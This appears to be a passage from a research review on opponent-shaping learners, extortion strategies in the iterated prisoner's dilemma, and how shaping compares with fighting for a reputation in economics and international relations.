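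If both principals choose η = 3, each gets about 21, although each would get 30 if both agents swerved. Two naive learners get close to the same amount, an average of 20, because one learns to swerve and the other to go straight. Competition between the principals therefore loses most of the possible gain from shaping, but doesn't leave them worse off on average than naive learners. The outcome was better in the prisoner's dilemma because η = 3 was also close to the best choice there, and two agents that used it cooperated almost completely.

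The Chicken results of Lu and colleagues can likewise be read as payoffs to principals. M-MAML is their baseline with a learned starting policy. Each entry is again the row agent's payoff.

| Agent chosen | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS | Against M-MAML | Against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −85.96 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| M-FOS | −0.94 | −0.01 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| M-MAML | −0.42 | −1.08 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
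| Naive | −0.97 | −1.03 | −0.27 | 0.00 |

If the only options are M-FOS and LOLA, the principals face another game of Chicken. Two M-FOS agents get about 0 each. When LOLA plays M-FOS, LOLA gets 0.87 and M-FOS gets −0.94. Two LOLA agents get −85.96 each. These payoffs are close to the 0, 1, −1 and −100 of the original game, so delegating the decision to learning agents has not removed the conflict.

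With all four options available, no pair of choices is stable. LOLA is the best reply to M-FOS, M-MAML is the best reply to LOLA, and M-FOS is the best reply to M-MAML. Principals who kept switching to the best reply would cycle through these three.

M-FOS loses to LOLA in the table because it starts from a random policy. By the time M-FOS can choose its own policy, LOLA has already updated to go straight, and M-FOS's best response is to swerve. Lu and colleagues also trained a version of M-FOS that learns its starting policy. That version scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

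Only crashes lower the players' combined payoff, by 200 each time, so a combined payoff of −1 means that the agents crashed in 0.5% of rounds. Their individual payoffs imply that M-FOS went straight alone in nearly all the others. This result would be expected if M-FOS went straight in all 100 episodes, LOLA's random starting policy went straight half the time in the first episode, and LOLA swerved in the other 99.

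LOLA swerves because shaping has no effect on a co-player that is certain to go straight. The sigmoid function is flat there, so nothing LOLA does changes the co-player's predicted step. The shaping term vanishes, leaving only LOLA's ordinary gradient, which moves it toward swerving. The advantage in Chicken therefore goes to the agent that commits first, and a principal who can set the starting policy can make that commitment before learning starts.

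This change would make M-FOS the best reply to LOLA and break the cycle among principals, if its other results stayed the same. Lu and colleagues report the learned starting policy only against LOLA, so it is unclear what two such agents would do against each other. If each had learned to go straight from the first episode, they would crash immediately. A principal would also have to know in advance which agent the other side would deploy, since M-FOS trained against each kind of co-player separately.

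## Can the target of extortion resist it?

A target can always refuse to cooperate, but refusing benefits the target only if the extortioner responds by offering better terms. Press and Dyson raised this possibility in their original paper. Unlike a naive learner, a player with a "theory of mind" understands what the extortioner is doing and can treat the terms as an offer in an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

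When the target refuses to cooperate, the extortioner loses χ times as much as the target does. At the standard payoffs and χ = 3, a target that defects in every round instead of cooperating fully loses 3/7 per round, and the extortioner loses 9/7.

The target gains nothing by refusing an extortioner that never changes its strategy. If the extortioner switches permanently to tit-for-tat after n rounds of refusal, the target gains 1 per round from then on. With a discount factor of 0.96, refusing is worthwhile if n is at most 20. At χ = 7, the target loses less by refusing, so the limit rises to 39 rounds.

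Constant defection, however, is a poor way to make an extortioner switch to fairer terms. An extortioner gets −2 against a constant defector whatever its χ, so it gains nothing by lowering χ, and a learning extortioner would do best to stop cooperating altogether. To be effective, resistance has to give the extortioner a higher payoff for fairness than for extortion.

### Extortion in evolving populations

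In evolutionary models, strategies with higher payoffs spread, so extortion can die out without any target deciding to resist. Two extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff from each other, so extortioners in a large population do worse as they become more common.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) compares extortioners with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and otherwise switches. Suppose one such player joins M − 1 extortioners and gains g over mutual defection from each of them, for a total of (M − 1)g. Each extortioner gains χg from the newcomer and nothing from the other extortioners. The newcomer therefore does better than each extortioner if M is greater than χ + 1. At χ = 3, this requires a population of at least five.

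Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators, and at the standard payoffs with χ = 3, the two balance when extortioners make up 40% of the population. But constant defectors, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift can each invade this mixture. When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund allowed mutations to produce any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a rival matters more than earning a high payoff.

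In *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) reportedly found that extortion does not prevail in large populations. They also discussed strategies that extort only players who lack a shared tag, which would stop extortioners from harming each other. In *From extortion to generosity*, Stewart and Plotkin found that selection in large populations can favour generous zero-determinant strategies.

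*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the same difference between winning matches and earning points in a tournament of 204 strategies. Three zero-determinant extortioners each won at least 85% of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd, averaging about 1.8 points per turn. The top strategy won 23% of its matches but averaged 2.94 points per turn.

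Extortion does much better when extortioners and targets belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, so that extortioners never meet each other. However, once the targets cooperate unconditionally, constant defection gives extortioners an even higher payoff than extortion, and switching to it removes the targets' reason to cooperate. Extortion lasts only if the extortioners' population is slow to make this switch.

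Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and microbes evolving together. When the two evolved at similar rates, neither extorted the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts then evolved extortionate strategies. In one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. In each round, both players earned €0.30 if they both cooperated and €0.10 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the cooperator earned nothing.

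The table compares what the programs earned per round with the long-run payoffs that the zero-determinant formulas give if the person always cooperates.

| Program | χ | Program's actual payoff | Program's payoff if the person always cooperates | Person's payoff if always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | €0.192 | €0.37 | €0.19 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | €0.208 | €0.33 | €0.25 |
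| Mild generosity | 1.5 | €0.235 | €0.30 | €0.30 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | €0.237 | €0.30 | €0.30 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human partners but earned less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. Fewer than 14% of the people facing extortion gave in completely.

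Resisting the strong extortioner by cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a person about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret such defection as costly punishment, motivated partly by fairness. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

Simple reciprocity could explain part of the result, though. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, whereas the generous programs opened with cooperation and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. People who mostly copied their partner's last move would therefore have cooperated less with the extortionate programs even if they had not recognised the terms as unfair. *Evolutionary instability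 of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyses the data and casts doubt on selfish learning as a full explanation of how people adapted.

People's beliefs about their opponent also seem to matter. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. This fits the logic of the ultimatum, since punishing a program that will not change achieves little. The longer games also gave people more time to learn, so knowledge of the opponent may not be the only cause.

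Human extortioners can also persist when their partners punish them by defecting. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) studied people who could earn a bonus for outdoing their partners, which gave them a reason to keep extorting despite the punishment. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

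### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

A target can give an extortioner a reason to become fairer without changing its own strategy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a fixed strategy "unbending" if raising the extortion factor χ lowers an extortioner's payoff against it. The scale factor φ must also not affect the payoffs, so that the extortioner cannot make up the loss by changing φ.

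All generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending. Take the earlier example that cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 after CC, CD, DC and DD. It keeps its own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff at three times the co-player's. Let g be the generous player's gain over mutual defection, so the extortioner's gain is χg. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 1, so

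1 − g = 3(1 − χg), and g = 2/(3χ − 1).

| χ | Extortioner against a full cooperator | Extortioner against the generous strategy | Generous player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −1.60 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
| 7 | −0.60 | −1.30 | −1.90 |

Raising χ increases an extortioner's payoff against a full cooperator but reduces it against the generous strategy, so an extortioner that learns from its payoffs lowers χ towards 1 when facing the latter. At χ = 3, the generous player gets 0.18 less than it would by giving in, whereas with constant defection it would get 0.43 less. The extortioner has little incentive to lower χ at first, since going from 3 to 2 raises its payoff by only 0.05, but the incentive grows as χ falls.

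No other opponent can get more than −1 from this strategy either. If it did, the generous player would also get more than −1, and the two players cannot both do better than mutual cooperation. A shaper that changes its policy between episodes faces the same limit because the strategy does not learn.

Another unbending strategy, PSO Gambler, came from an automated search for high-scoring strategies. Its probabilities of cooperating are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, raising χ from 1 to 2 lowers an extortioner's payoff against PSO Gambler from 3 to 1.99, according to the formulas in Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same change raises the extortioner's payoff to 3.5.

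Chen and colleagues then placed players on a grid where they met only their neighbours. When the only strategies were extortion and unconditional cooperation, extortioners' long-run share of the population approached half as χ grew. Adding PSO Gambler limited extortioners to about 28% of the population, while PSO Gambler made up 39%. These figures are for the case where mutations are rare and payoffs only weakly affect which strategies spread.

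Not every unbending strategy can lead a defector to cooperate. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), also by Chen and Fu, gives a family of examples that includes 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.125 at the standard payoffs. Against this strategy, a learner that never cooperates after a defection and adjusts only how often it returns cooperation can end up in two ways. If it starts above one third, it learns to return cooperation every time and earns −1, while if it starts below one third, it learns constant defection and earns −1.6. The extortioners among these learners return cooperation more than half the time, so they all become fair, but a constant defector keeps defecting.

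An extortioner can also do worse than its target when S + T is less than 2P. Suppose that R = 1, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0. By the formulas in *Outlearning extortioners*, an extortioner with χ = 2 then averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner still enforces its two-to-one relation, but because both averages are negative, it loses twice as much as its target.

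If both players adapt, the outcome depends on their relative speeds of adaptation. Chen and Fu varied these speeds and found that initially unbending players could still bring about fairness while learning, as long as they stayed partly unbending. If neither player changes, their payoffs stay unequal, at −1.25 and −1.75 in the example with χ = 3 on both sides.

### Language models against extortionate programs

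*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open language models against the four programs from the 2014 human experiment. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in that experiment apart from scale. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to the model to maximise its total score.

The table gives two differences in the models' cooperation rates, in percentage points. The first is their rate with generous programs minus their rate with extortionate ones. The second is their rate after both players cooperated minus their rate after only the program defected.

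| Model | Generous minus extortionate | After mutual cooperation minus after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 | −28 |

The first difference was about 34 points for people, close to DeepSeek's. The first three models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, and they mostly ended up near mutual defection against extortionate programs. Llama cooperated more with extortionate programs than with generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

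A model that behaves very differently with different programs is responding to its partner, but this doesn't show that it chooses well. Full cooperation with the strong extortioner would earn about 1.9 points per round in the long run, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The programs could not learn, so a model could never get better terms by refusing to cooperate.

Some of the defection seems to have come from short-sighted calculation rather than resistance. In examples of its reasoning, Qwen assigned the program a fixed probability of cooperating and compared the expected payoffs of a single round. Defection always has the higher payoff in that comparison because the comparison ignores how the program will respond. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total, the difference between its treatment of generous and extortionate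 programs rose from 53 to 80 points. Its cooperation with generous programs became higher and more stable, but it still quickly stopped cooperating with extortionate ones, although giving in would have earned it more.

### Learning when to stop cooperating

An agent can also resist exploitation by cooperating until its co-player's behaviour falls too far short of what the agent expects. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (October 2026), Morri, Abusitta and colleagues built such an agent, which uses only its own rewards. The agent predicts how its co-player will respond to each of its possible actions. It then estimates what the outcome is worth to the co-player from what it would be worth to itself in the co-player's place. Adding this value to its own produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one.

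The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by the co-player, it compares the move's value with the value it would expect from a cooperative partner and adds any shortfall to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

Morri and colleagues tested two versions of their agent against a co-player that learned by PPO. One always used its cooperative policy, and the other switched between policies. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The always-cooperative version averaged 0.7 while the PPO learner averaged 3.7. With the switching version, the two players' combined payoff was 5.99 out of a possible 6, so both must have cooperated in nearly every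 round. A pair of PPO learners had a combined payoff of 2. The result was the same whether the agent learned its policies beforehand or during play.

The switching rule was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, the orchard and river game. The combined reward averaged 16 with switching and 18 with unconditional cooperation, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Success in that game depends more on coordinating the work than on punishing a selfish partner.

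Morri and colleagues did not test their agent against extortioners or shapers, which might learn to stay just within its limits. In their prisoner's dilemma, a co-player gains 1 each time it defects against the cooperating agent and loses 2 in each round of punishment, when both defect. If the agent tolerates m defections before punishing for K rounds, the co-player gains overall by defecting whenever m is greater than 2K.

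A very strict threshold also punishes accidental defections. At the standard payoffs, an extortioner with χ = 1.1 returns cooperation about 97% of the time. In a short game, it would be hard to tell from a fair reciprocator that errs in 3% of its moves. Tolerating this mild extortion lowers the target's payoff by only about 0.06 per round, while punishing every lapse could end a profitable partnership.

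A fixed strategy avoids being shaped, but it cannot adjust to partners that never cooperate. Against a constant defector, the generous strategy earns less than it would by defecting. An agent that adapts can avoid such losses, but other agents learned to exploit both LOLA's updates and the in-context learning of Weis and colleagues' agents. An agent that stopped adapting would prevent this kind of extortion, but it could no longer learn which strangers are willing to cooperate.

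## Is shaping by threatened losses a way of fighting for reputation?

People, firms and states sometimes accept a loss in one dispute so that others will expect them to stand firm in the next. Shapers also give up payoff now to change what a co-player does later. The main difference is that reputation works through what others believe about an actor, whereas a shaper works by changing the co-player's own policy. This difference is large when the co-player learns by gradient steps, and smaller when it infers from play what kind of agent it faces.

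### Why a firm might fight the first entrant

The standard economic model of reputation is the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. An incumbent firm has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a new rival decides whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent either gives way and shares the market or fights a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs for each town, where m is greater than 1 and g lies between 0 and 1:

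| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | m |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives way | g | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | g − 1 | −1 |

An entrant's average payoff from entering is g minus the chance of a fight, so it enters if that chance is below g. The incumbent would like every entrant to expect a fight, but Selten showed that rational entrants won't. In the last town, a fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 and there is no later entrant to deter, so the incumbent gives way and the entrant enters. A fight in the second-to-last town cannot change that outcome, so the incumbent gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten found this implausible, because real entrants would surely notice a long record of fights.

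Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by adding a little doubt. Entrants believe with probability p that the incumbent is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. A weak incumbent may then fight in order to pass for a strong one. Working backwards shows how much doubt this takes:

- With one town left, a weak incumbent gives way, so the entrant stays out only if p exceeds g.
- With two towns left, a weak incumbent whose reputation is low fights just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's belief to g. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/g. The entrant stays out if p/g exceeds g, which means that p exceeds g².
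- With n towns left, the entrant stays out if p exceeds gⁿ.

Since gⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, a small doubt protects the incumbent for most of a long game. In Kreps and Wilson's example, g is one half and entrants start with a belief of 10%. No rival enters until three towns remain. The next rival expects a fight with probability 40%, and enters. The belief then rises to 25% if the incumbent fights, or falls permanently to zero if it gives way.

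Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result from a different doubt, the entrants' suspicion that the incumbent may be following a simple rule, such as fighting everyone. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. In their model, as the entrants' doubt shrinks towards zero, the threat continues to deter entry but fights almost never happen, so a reputation could deter entry without an observer seeing any fighting.

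Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, generalised the argument. Suppose opponents think there is some chance, however small, that a long-lived player always uses its Stackelberg strategy, the one it would most like to commit to. Then the player's payoff in any equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the full Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient. The intuition, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Reputation Effects*, is that if the player always takes the same action, short-lived opponents eventually expect it and play their best reply.

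According to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, the payoff a player can guarantee itself through reputation is generally lower against one long-lived opponent than against a sequence of short-lived ones. A long-lived opponent will play again, which gives it reasons to resist that a one-time entrant lacks.

Reputation also depends on others having no better source of information. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of every period. If the incumbent is weak, the signals tend to erode its reputation, so it has less reason to fight. When the signal is informative enough, even a very long game does not produce full deterrence. They also find that if fighting costs more than a certain amount, full deterrence fails however patient the incumbent is. As the signals become perfectly revealing, the outcome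 returns to Selten's, in which every rival enters.

### Do states fight for their reputations?

In international relations, states fight for a reputation for resolve, the extent to which a state will risk war to get what it wants. Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that commitments are interdependent, so if the United States failed to answer a Soviet probe in one place, it would invite bolder ones elsewhere. President Truman justified intervening in Korea on similar grounds.

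Several scholars later searched the historical record for this effect and found little. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in peripheral regions. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders explain an adversary's retreat by the circumstances of the crisis, not by the adversary's character, so a reputation for weakness doesn't form, though he allowed that a reputation for firmness might. Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and concluded that leaders judged an adversary's threats by its power and its interests in the dispute. On this view, a state that fights only to protect its reputation wastes lives and money.

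Against these critics, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argued in *Revisiting Reputation* that a state's past conduct changes what others believe about its interests, so "interests" and "reputation" are not rival explanations. They also argued that the critics had looked for evidence at the wrong time, because leaders absorb this information before a crisis begins and discuss newer evidence once it has begun. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. A study of only the weeks after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

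They therefore used records of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 to examine which states others chose to challenge. A state that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after controlling for how often it became involved in disputes. A state without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before.

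Third parties were also more likely to challenge a state that had yielded. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country to which the state had yielded, the increase in the chance of a challenge was about 60%, down from over 100%. The effect carried over less from one issue to another. After a state yielded over territory, a new territorial challenge was more than fifteen times as likely, but after it yielded over something else, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant. These are correlations, and a state may yield because of a weakness that challengers can also see. But the results fit a moderate version of Schelling's claim better than they fit the view that past conduct doesn't matter.

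More recent scholarship has moved the same way. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of several newer books, describes progress towards a consensus that reputation matters, with more attention to when it does. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* notes growing agreement that leaders, as well as states, have reputations.

### Comparing the parts

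Both shaping and fighting for reputation involve a loss now and a gain later. The table compares the chain store with a shaper that faces a single naive learner.

| | Fighting for reputation | Shaping a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now | The incumbent loses money in a price war | The shaper plays a policy that pays less in the current episode |
| What carries the effect forward | A belief about what kind of actor the incumbent is | A change in the learner's policy |
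| Who has to observe | Anyone who may challenge the incumbent later | Only the learner, through its own payoffs |
| Effect on third parties | They stay out if they know the record | None, unless they copy the learner's parameters |
| What ends the effect | A surrender, or reliable news about the actor's type | Further learning in the other direction |

The threatened losses also differ in credibility. A weak incumbent's threat is partly a bluff, because in the last town it would rather give way than fight. When a shaper's policy stays fixed for a whole episode, its threat is real, because the policy will respond to the learner's defection as specified, whether or not the response benefits the shaper.

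### An ultimatum to a learning proposer

Shaping by threatened losses most closely matches fighting for reputation in a small ultimatum game. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* uses a version in which a proposer divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair offer but can reject an unfair one, in which case both get nothing.

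This game has the same structure as the chain-store game. A fair offer corresponds to staying out, an unfair offer to entering, and a rejection to a fight. If we subtract $5 from the proposer's payoffs and divide by $8, and subtract $2 from the responder's and divide by $2, we get exactly the payoffs of Kreps and Wilson, with g = 3/8 and m = 1.5. Their result therefore applies to a responder who meets a series of proposers who see all earlier rounds. If these proposers think there is even a 1% chance that the responder prefers rejecting unfair offers, all but the last four will make fair offers.

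LOLA reaches the same behaviour by another route. Let f be the chance that the proposer makes a fair offer and a the chance that the responder accepts an unfair one. The average payoffs are

- proposer: 5f + 8(1 − f)a
- responder: 5f + 2(1 − f)a

The responder's payoff rises with a at the rate 2(1 − f), which is never negative, because $2 is better than nothing. A naive responder therefore always moves towards accepting unfair offers.

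A shaping responder also considers how the proposer will learn. The proposer's payoff changes with f at the rate 5 − 8a, so it moves towards fairness only when the responder accepts fewer than five in eight unfair offers. Its predicted step is η(5 − 8a), which shrinks by 8η for each unit that the responder adds to a. Each unit of f is worth 5 − 2a to the responder. Multiplying these effects gives the shaping term, and the responder's whole update is in the direction of

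2(1 − f) − 8η(5 − 2a).

This is negative, and the responder moves towards rejecting unfair offers, when

η > (1 − f) / (4(5 − 2a)).

If f and a are both one half, the threshold is about 0.03. This calculation uses the original first-order LOLA update and treats the probabilities as the parameters. With η = 0.1, well above the threshold, the responder compares its options as follows.

| Chance of accepting an unfair offer | Responder's payoff now | Predicted chance of a fair offer after one step | Responder's payoff after that step |
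|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 | 60% | $3.40 |
| 40% | $2.90 | 68% | $3.66 |

Rejecting more often costs the responder ten cents now and earns it about 26 cents after the proposer's next step. An incumbent that fights an entrant also takes a loss now to gain more later.

The two explanations still make different predictions in this game. A responder can build a reputation only if proposers are unsure of its preferences. If every proposer knew for certain that the responder preferred $2 to nothing, Selten's argument would apply and the responder would face unfair offers in every round. LOLA's responder can shape a naive proposer even without that uncertainty, because the proposer adjusts to how often the responder rejects its offers, whatever the reason.

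The responders also differ near the end of the game. A reputation is worthless in the last round, so a responder that only pretends to prefer rejection accepts any offer. LOLA's formula doesn't include how many rounds remain, so its responder would still move towards rejection.

Shaping and fighting for reputation also differ when the other player is stubborn. The paper's agents adjust log-odds, so a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves. In these parameters, the threshold for η is 0.5 when f = a = 0.5, but it rises to about 7 if fair offers fall to 10% and a is unchanged. The paper uses η = 1, so its responder would hold out against an undecided proposer but give in to one that had nearly settled on unfair offers. An incumbent watched by later entrants would still have reason to fight a stubborn entrant, because the fight could influence the next one.

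SOS, a more cautious variant of LOLA, never holds out in this game. It may not reverse LookAhead's direction, so a responder with one parameter always moves towards accepting more. This rule protects SOS from overconfidence in some games, but here it prevents SOS from making a useful threat. The paper shows only which way each learner would move from a given point, so it leaves open whether a LOLA responder would end up with mostly fair offers.

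### Where the analogy fails

In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers such as M-FOS often invest in cooperation first and take the larger share later. A chain store instead fights first and enjoys the peace later. M-FOS is more like a firm that earns a reputation for good quality and then cuts corners, which economists also study with reputation models. Kreps and Wilson mention players who want to seem "benevolent" as well as those who want to seem tough. The early cooperation is therefore evidence against comparing shaping to building a reputation for resolve, but not against comparing it to building other kinds of reputation.

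A more basic difficulty is that a naive learner holds no beliefs, including any about the shaper's resolve. In the experiments with exact gradients, it computes how its payoff would change if it changed its own policy, given the shaper's actual policy. None of the shaper's policy is hidden, so the shaper has nothing to build a reputation about. Even the co-player that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance cooperated on unequal terms, so it gave in to a commitment it could see.

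Shaping also differs from fighting for reputation because a learner's policy changes gradually and can change back, whereas a single surrender permanently destroys a reputation in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium. The learner in the earlier example kept no record of having been exploited, which is why the shaper could keep alternating between defection and extortion.

Most shaping experiments have only two players, so they can't show any effect on outsiders, but this alone doesn't rule out reputation. Kreps and Wilson note that their analysis is unchanged if a single rival has repeated chances to enter, because that rival also learns from earlier fights. Milgrom and Roberts do rely on having many entrants, since in their account the incumbent fights one rival mainly to discourage the rest.

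Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival with a reputation of its own to protect. Each side is then unsure of the other's payoffs, and both accept losses in the hope that the other will yield first, as in a price war or a game of Chicken. Two LOLA agents that crash in Chicken behave similarly, but for a different reason. A firm persists because its rival might be weak, and it eventually gives up if the rival doesn't. The LOLA agents both go straight because their formula wrongly predicts that the other is about to swerve, and crashing doesn't correct the formula.

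### Agents that infer whom they face

The analogy works better for agents that learn in context. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* had to work out whether they faced another learner or a fixed random strategy. Entrants in Milgrom and Roberts's model have a similar doubt, since they suspect that the incumbent follows a simple rule. An agent that plays firmly in the early rounds can then influence what its co-player infers, as well as what the co-player has been rewarded for.

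Telling the agents at the start whom they faced led to mutual defection. Dilmé and Kolb's model contains a similar effect, since an actor has less reason to build a reputation when others can learn its type directly. The match is only partial, because the networks infer how a co-player will respond, which need not involve estimating how much loss it would bear. They also begin each game with no record of the previous one, so any reputation an agent acquires lasts for at most 100 rounds, with one co-player.

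The game of Chicken provides a different kind of support. When two SOS learners in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* had different look-ahead rates, the one with the higher rate stopped simulating its co-player before moving and always went straight. The co-player learned to swerve, and the aggressive agent's payoff approached 40, the highest available. The paper compares this to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schelling also wrote about such moves, but they work through visible commitment, so the driver doesn't need a reputation for courage.

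Research on people suggests that the distinction between reputation and shaping may be too sharp. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, model a population in which some players only adapt to their own past experience. Other, farsighted players forecast how the adaptive players will change over several periods and "teach" them by choosing the course of play with the highest discounted payoff, which is close to what opponent-shaping agents do.

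Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to data from experiments that included repeated trust games, in which one side does not know the other's type. It predicted behaviour better than a version of the standard model in which players update beliefs about types. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, by Chong, Camerer and Ho, applies the same idea to a long-lived player who faces a group of short-lived ones. If people who seem to respect a reputation are often just adapting to past payoffs, some of what economists call reputation may be shaping. But the two remain distinct under Milgrom and Roberts's definition of reputation, which requires beliefs about unknown characteristics.

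### Experiments that would tell them apart

An experimenter could distinguish shaping from fighting for reputation by changing who learns, who watches and what they know. The ultimatum game suits this test because a responder that rejects an offer clearly gives up its share. The table gives the predictions for a responder that has been rejecting unfair offers.

| Change to the experiment | If the responder is shaping the proposer | If the responder is protecting its reputation |
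|---|---|---|
| The proposer stops learning, but future proposers are watching | Rejections stop | Rejections continue |
| The proposer keeps learning, but nobody else is watching | Rejections continue | Rejections become less common, because fewer people's beliefs are at stake |
| The proposer learns the responder's true payoffs | Little change | Rejections lose their purpose |
| A new proposer sees only the record of past rounds | No effect on its first offer | Its first offer is fairer after a record of rejections |

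For the first two rows, the responder must be able to detect the change, or the experimenter must train it separately under each condition. Otherwise it might keep rejecting offers out of habit. Both conditions are also necessary. If the proposer stopped learning and no one else was there, the responder would have nobody left to influence, so either explanation would fit if rejections stopped.

The newcomer test is the most direct. The experimenter would randomly show each newcomer a record of the responder either rejecting or accepting offers, then compare the newcomers' first offers to that responder. A difference could come only from the record. The newcomers would need earlier training in which records were informative, because an untrained network would not have learned to use them. Showing a record from a different game would test whether they had learned something general about the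 responder's willingness to bear losses. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results for territorial disputes suggest that, even among states, such lessons carry over only weakly.

Their analysis of uninvolved countries found an effect, and it is the closest thing to a newcomer test on real actors. No study of opponent shaping appears to have run a newcomer test. Khan and colleagues came close to the test in the first row with a learner that stopped learning partway through, which SHAPER then exploited. But SHAPER stopped investing in cooperation, not in punishment, and there was no audience.

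Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether learning agents punish. Their agents set prices in a market with two firms, where keeping prices high counts as cooperation and undercutting as defection. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the other firm's next price in the copy and the original. This method reveals threats that never show in normal play, which is necessary if successful threats are rarely carried out. The response can be compared with a baseline, since even a firm that cares only about current profit would follow between 29% and 44% of a price cut.

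One of the agents, a small language model called Qwen3-0.6B, learned to set prices against a scripted rival that cheated by undercutting. In one run, training credited each price with later profits as well as current ones, and the model learned to match a 10% price cut in full. When training counted only current profits, it matched just 3% of the cut. The response therefore depended on counting future profits, as both shaping and reputation require. But it was unreliable, and was strong enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

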